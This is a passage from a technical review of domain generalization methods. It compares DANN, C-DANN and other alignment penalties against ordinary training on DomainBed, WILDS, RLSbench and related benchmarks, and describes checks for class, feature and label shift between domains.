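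The scores do not show that one of these two methods suits object photographs and the other does not. They would if the common rule were a good guide, whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image.

A second selection rule holds out each training domain in turn and keeps the settings with the best average accuracy on those domains. Under this rule, the gap between ordinary training and the adversarial methods widened, with average accuracies of 63.8% for ordinary training, 61.2% for DANN and 61.1% for C-DANN. Much of the difference came from the digits, where the adversarial methods were erratic. DANN fell to 89.1% on rotated digits, with a standard error of 5.5 points.

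WILDS, from about the same time, collects datasets whose shifts arose in practice, such as the Camelyon17 hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) cited DomainBed and WILDS in concluding that no family of invariance methods consistently beat ordinary training on real-world benchmarks. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out that the largest gains on WILDS came from larger models and better data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

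Results had changed little by 2026. Yeom and colleagues report average accuracy across PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita with the same type of network, a ResNet-50. The averages were 68.9% for ordinary training, 68.7% for DANN and 67.9% for class-conditional DANN.

Their results for unequal class proportions, given earlier, do show differences beyond the noise. On TerraIncognita, ordinary training's lead over each of the two adversarial methods is more than six times its standard error. But the scores on those datasets are surprisingly high, with ordinary training reaching 97.1% on PACS, compared with 85.5% on the standard version. The earlier work that supplied these baselines may have tested on domains that were also in the training data, so the results are better evidence about class imbalance than about new domains.

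### Larger pretrained models

On some of these benchmarks, large pretrained models already make almost no errors. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on features from CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, and from DINOv2, which learned from images alone. With ordinary training on the pooled sources, average accuracy on PACS was as follows:

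| Feature extractor | Small or base version | Largest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 95.0% (ViT-B/32) | 98.6% (ViT-L/14) |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% (ViT-S/14) | 96.1% (ViT-L/14) |

DomainBed's ResNet-50 misclassified 14.3% of PACS images, while the largest CLIP model misclassified only 1.4%, so no alignment method could improve that CLIP model's accuracy by more than 1.4 points. The paper's own method adds information about the domain to the features, which is the opposite of alignment. It usually helped, but the largest models gained little or nothing.

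A high score may also not measure generalization to a new domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites evidence that web-scale training data already contain images from the test domains, so CLIP may have seen sketches before being tested on them as a held-out domain. The paper also warns that naively training CLIP for invariance can make it forget what it learned before. Its proposed method makes the model more aware of domains while separating that information from classification, and it uses 33 datasets to make the evaluation harder. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks have too few classes and images to test models like CLIP properly.

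There still seems to be no direct comparison of DANN and C-DANN on models of this size using DomainBed's tuning rules. Such a comparison would need a dataset on which these models make more mistakes than they do on PACS.

### Changing one kind of shift at a time

A benchmark average mixes several kinds of shift, so it can hide a method that helps with one and harms another. Wiles and colleagues separated them. They took six image datasets, chose one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance, and controlled how the two occurred together in training. With shape as the label and colour as the nuisance, the three shifts are:

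- Spurious correlation: most squares are red in training, but colour and shape are unrelated in the test.
- Low-data drift: training contains only a few red shapes.
- Unseen data shift: training contains no red shapes at all.

"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models. Five of the methods, including DANN and CORAL, were domain generalization methods that aimed to learn features independent of the nuisance attribute.

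No method was always best. For spurious correlations, the most reliable approach was to train a second network to redraw each image with a different value of the nuisance, then add these images to the training data. Pretraining worked best for low-data drift, as did pretraining and standard augmentation for unseen data shift. The domain generalization methods gave limited gains, rarely much more than simple augmentation. Wiles and colleagues rate DANN as generally the best of the more complex approaches, with its clearest gains under low-data drift and unseen data shift.

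That pattern fits the theory. Under a spurious correlation, red and blue images contain different proportions of squares, so matching their features conflicts with recognising shapes. This conflict disappears when colour is unrelated to shape. But Wiles and colleagues didn't test a class-conditional method, so we can't tell from their study whether matching within classes would have worked better under the correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from the same three shifts and studies shifts that occur together.

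The choice of attributes also had a large effect. On one dataset, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when colour was the label, but not to unseen colours when shape was the label. The effect of augmentation also depended on the task. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but reduced accuracy on the stained tissue in Camelyon17.

### Changing the class proportions

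Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested domain adaptation under increasingly unequal class proportions in *RLSbench*. They started with 56 source–target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The domains in these pairs already differed in P(X|Y), and the researchers resampled the target data to change P(Y), which gave 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 adaptation methods with training on the source alone.

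A parameter α controls the severity of the shift, with smaller values making the target's class frequencies more unequal. If ten classes are equally common before the shift, two random examples have a 10% chance of sharing a class. By the paper's formula, the chance in the target rises to 18% on average at α = 10 and to 70% at α = 0.5, where one or two classes usually dominate.

Adaptation often beat source-only training when class proportions changed little or not at all. At α = 0.5, every method except Noisy Student did worse than source-only training. These included adversarial alignment methods as well as methods that, like Noisy Student, train on their own guessed labels.

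Two corrections repaired most of the damage:

1. Before each pass through the data, draw equal numbers of source examples from each class, and equal numbers of target examples from each *predicted* class.
2. After training, estimate the target's true class proportions and multiply the classifier's probabilities by them.

The first correction removes the conflict between matching P(φ) and matching P(φ|Y) if the predictions are good enough. The second is the posterior correction described earlier. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when P(Y) stayed fixed.

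Garg and colleagues found that the importance-weighted versions of DANN and CDAN from Tachet des Combes and colleagues did better than the unweighted versions, but often did worse than source-only training under severe shifts. These results are less encouraging than the original IWDAN results. Garg and colleagues chose the stopping point using source data, whereas the original results used the best target accuracy at any point in training.

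The best method also depended on the type of data. With both corrections, FixMatch, which learns from guessed labels on altered images, was best on images, and CDAN was best on tables. On text, nothing beat source-only training with the second correction. (RLSbench calls CDAN "CDANN", but it is not the C-DANN in DomainBed.)

### Choosing the penalty from the causal graph

Kaur and colleagues tested whether it helps to know how a nuisance relates to the label. Their method, CACM, takes this relation as input and uses it to pick the penalty. If the nuisance is correlated with the label, CACM chooses between the marginal and conditional penalties much as Veitch and colleagues do. If the nuisance is independent of the label, both penalties are valid.

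The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of CACM and of methods that always use the same penalty. For the bird dataset, it shows accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst.

| Task and nuisance | Ordinary | MMD | Class-by-class MMD | DANN | C-DANN | CACM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
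| Toys, viewing angle | 78.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 80.5 |
| Toys, lighting and angle | 64.0 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 69.6 |
| Birds, background | 66.0 | 68.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 84.5 |
| Birds, background and weather | 37.0 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 70.5 |

Rotation is independent of the digit, so matching P(X) and matching P(X|Y) are both right, and all the methods score within about half a point of one another. A benchmark built on this kind of shift can't show which target is better.

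CACM's lead is much larger for lighting and background, which are correlated with the label. As in the earlier lighting experiment, part of the lead comes from knowing the nuisance for every training image. But this information only helps if the method uses it correctly. When Kaur and colleagues swapped the roles of lighting and viewing angle, accuracy on the toys fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, close to that of ordinary training.

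The results for birds are harder to explain because the better target depended on the penalty. Matching within classes was 9 points better than matching overall with the kernel penalty, but almost 9 points worse with the adversarial penalty. Both differences are about twice their standard errors.

### Why are the differences so small?

Balanced benchmarks are a good explanation for why DANN and C-DANN score similarly. Garg and colleagues note that most adaptation benchmarks have little or no change in P(Y). Tan, Yang and Huang (2024), in *Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective*, likewise say the domain has little influence on the label in typical classification tasks, though not in regression or in segmentation, where the model labels every part of an image. If class proportions are equal across domains, a perfect conditional match is also a marginal match,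 so the two penalties favour many of the same features. But equal proportions are the most favourable case for marginal alignment, so they can't explain why it fails to beat ordinary training.

Outside the coloured digits, model selection explains little of C-DANN's deficit to ordinary training on DomainBed. The benchmark's main rule selects settings by accuracy on the training domains, which an alignment penalty tends to reduce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also selected them by accuracy on the test domain, allowing each method 20 evaluations. This cut C-DANN's deficit from 0.9 points to 0.2, but nearly all of the change comes from the coloured digits, where C-DANN rose from 51.9% to 62.0%. Without them, the deficit is 1.0 point under the first rule and 0.9 under the second.

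Model selection matters more in some other settings. In RLSbench, using target accuracy instead of source accuracy to decide when to stop training changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables. Changes of that size can easily exceed the difference between two alignment targets.

The form of the penalty also matters. DANN, MMD and CORAL all try to match P(φ), but their DomainBed averages range from 66.4% to 67.2%, a wider gap than the 0.3 points between DANN and C-DANN. CORAL scored highest, although it is the weakest measure of mismatch because it compares only means and covariances. There would be no obvious reason for this result if the penalties matched distributions as well as the theory assumes.

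According to *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, a model that works in every domain must predict as well as possible in each training domain, and its features must keep all the information about the causes of the label. Alignment can violate both conditions by removing useful features, and the invariance it aims for can't be verified with only a few training domains. The paper argues that combining several models is safer because it preserves more information.

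SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and has no alignment term, reaches 72.0% in Yeom and colleagues' table, 3.1 points above ordinary training. These datasets therefore leave room to improve on ordinary training, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had wondered about. A lack of room for improvement can't explain why DANN and C-DANN gained nothing with a ResNet-50.

Strong pretraining explains the results of the newest models better than it explains the older results. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining often helped a lot, presumably because the features were already insensitive to changes such as scale and colour, which would leave less for an alignment penalty to remove. Their results for real images were less clear. On Camelyon17 with unseen hospitals, DANN and augmentation worked better than pretraining. Galstyan and colleagues, however, had far fewer errors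 on the same dataset with frozen pretrained features than with a network trained from scratch.

The benchmark may reward ordinary training. On many datasets, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that this strong positive relation is absent from benchmarks where the nuisance's correlation with the label reverses in the new domain. Where the relation is strong, a method that gives up source accuracy for invariance is at a disadvantage, and its low score is weak evidence of how it would perform under a reversal.

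### Which shifts occur in real data?

Tabular data give the clearest measurements because they have few enough inputs to study one at a time. WhyShift, a testbed by Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues (2023), covers natural shifts in five tabular datasets, such as differences between US states. The most common type of shift was a change in P(Y|X). Across the 15 prediction tasks in TableShift, by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), the loss of accuracy in a new domain was strongly related to the change in P(Y).

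The two findings are compatible because a change in class proportions usually changes P(Y|X) as well, as it does between clinics A and B. Neither finding supports the assumption that only P(X) changes.

Several shifts also tend to happen together. Garg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive tests changed over the same period as treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. P(X|Y) therefore changed along with P(Y), so label shift alone doesn't describe what happened. The estimates by Reddy and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this.

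These measurements don't show how common each shift is in images. A table often omits important causes of the label, while a clear photograph usually contains almost everything needed to name the object in it.

### Do causes predict better in new domains?

The argument for the common rule assumes that P(Y|X) is more stable when X causes Y. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests a consequence of this assumption on 16 tabular tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt selected the features that causally influence the label, trained models on those features alone and on all available features, and compared the models in new domains.

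The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy in the new domain as the models with all the features. Higher accuracy alone would not refute the causal argument, since a model with more information can lose more accuracy in a new domain and still be more accurate there. They conclude that practitioners might as well use every feature.

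The findings held up after accounting for mistakes in classifying the features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose variables that did no better. Recent causal methods for domain generalization did not outperform standard models trained on the same causal features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the study didn't test the causal theory under the conditions the theory assumes. Nastl and Hardt had not checked whether the features classified as causes had a stable relation to the label before including them, and several did not. Some non-causal features were stable, so it is unsurprising that models with access to them did better.

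The reply is right about what the theory requires, but it weakens the practical case for the rule. Knowing that a feature causes the label evidently wasn't enough to know that its relation to the label would stay the same. One reason may be omitted causes, as in the earlier example where the risk at a given age depended on how many people smoked. Someone who chooses features by first checking whether their relation to the label is stable across labelled domains no longer relies on the causal direction to predict that stability.

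### Checks with labelled source domains

A practitioner with labels from at least two domains can measure much of what they would otherwise guess from the causal rule. Three comparisons cover the main cases.

The first step is to count the examples of each class in each domain. If class shares differ between domains by more than sampling error, a penalty on differences in P(X) will conflict with accuracy unless sampling or weighting corrects for the imbalance.

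A second check is whether the features differ between domains within a class. One way is to compute the MMD between the ill patients of two clinics, then shuffle the clinic labels among those patients and recompute it, perhaps a thousand times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The healthy patients need the same test. Another option is to train a classifier to predict the clinic from the features of one class and see whether it beats chance on patients left out of its training data.

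The remaining check is whether the labels differ between domains given the features. It compares two models: one predicts the label from φ(X), and the other also receives the name of the domain. If the second predicts held-out labels better, P(Y|φ) differs between domains. With equal numbers of patients from clinics A and B, knowing the clinic reduces the lowest achievable logarithmic loss from 0.45 to 0.38. For clinics A and C, knowing the clinic does not reduce the loss.

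The results for the earlier clinics show how to combine the checks.

| Clinics | Class shares | Symptom within each class | Illness given the symptom | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Differ | Same | Differs | Keep the symptom and correct for class shares |
| A and C | Differ | Differs | Same | Keep the symptom and the old classifier |
| A and D | Same | Differs | Differs | Drop the symptom or learn its new meaning |

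Y causes X in all three rows, but the right response differs. For A and C, both kinds of penalty would wrongly penalise the symptom.

If someone has recorded a nuisance, the data can sometimes also reveal how it is linked to the label. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure for cases where every nuisance is on record, all the correlated ones have the same type of link, and the stable features don't vary by domain:

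1. If the label is independent of the domain given the nuisance, the link comes from selection.
2. If not, check whether the input is independent of the domain given the nuisance and the label. If it is, the label causes the nuisance.
3. Otherwise, the two share a hidden cause.

If the stable features vary by domain, the data can't distinguish these cases, so the answer has to come from knowledge of how the data arose.

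### Splitting a drop in accuracy

When a model does worse in one labelled domain than in another, it helps to know how much of the loss comes from different inputs and how much from different labels for the same inputs. Let R_S(x) and R_T(x) be the model's average loss at input x in the two domains. Then

$$\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_S=\underbrace{E_T[R_S(X)]-E_S[R_S(X)]}_{\text{from } P(X)}+\underbrace{E_T[R_T(X)-R_S(X)]}_{\text{from } P(Y|X)}$$

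The term E_T[R_S(X)] is the error we would see on the target's inputs if they were labeled as in the source. We can estimate it by reweighting the source examples, as long as the source covers the target's inputs.

The earlier model, which predicts illness for everyone over 65, has an error of 30% for older patients and 10% for younger ones. Suppose older patients make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, and a new treatment has reduced the share of older patients who are ill from 70% in the source to 60% in the target. The model's error for older patients is then 40% in the target, and its total error rises from 14% to 28%. Without the treatment, the total error in the target would have been 22%, so the change in P(X) adds 8 percentage points and the change in P(Y|X) adds 6.

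Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle incomplete overlap by making the comparison on inputs that are common in both domains. Their shared distribution has a density proportional to

$$\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}$$

The comparison starts with source inputs and moves to inputs shared by both domains, then switches from source labels to target labels, and finally moves from the shared inputs to target inputs. The first and last steps measure the effect of the change in P(X), and the middle step measures the effect of the change in P(Y|X).

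In the example, older patients make up 36% of the shared distribution. The error rises from 14% to 17.2%, then to 20.8%, and finally to 28%. In this split, P(X) accounts for the first and last steps, which total 10.4 points, and P(Y|X) accounts for only the 3.6 points in the middle. Both splits add up to the full 14-point increase. They differ because the labels changed only for older patients, who are more common in the target than in the shared distribution. The size of each part therefore depends on which inputs we use to compare the labels.

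If the second part is large, marginal alignment lacks its usual justification. The cause could be new class proportions, a missing input or a new definition of the label, so the earlier checks are still necessary.

### What the checks miss

A test may find no difference because it has too few patients. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of ill patients at one clinic and 75% at another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, we need about 1,100 ill patients from each clinic. If 10% of patients are ill, that means about 11,000 records per clinic.

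The features also change during training, so checking the original inputs gives little information about the final φ. The discriminator used in training is a poor test of the result because the features were trained to increase its errors. Testing with a new discriminator and new examples is more reliable.

Even perfect tests describe only the domains in the sample. If a target hospital is drawn at random from the same population as four labelled source hospitals, it still has a one-in-five chance of exceeding all four on any one continuous measure, such as the change in a scanner's contrast. If it uses a type of scanner that none of the sources had, the sources provide no evidence about that scanner's effect.

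Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method assumes some invariance between the training domains and the new one, while ordinary training assumes that they have the same distribution. These assumptions can't be tested without data from the new domain, so a few labelled examples from it can be more useful than another source domain, especially if the sources all resemble one another.
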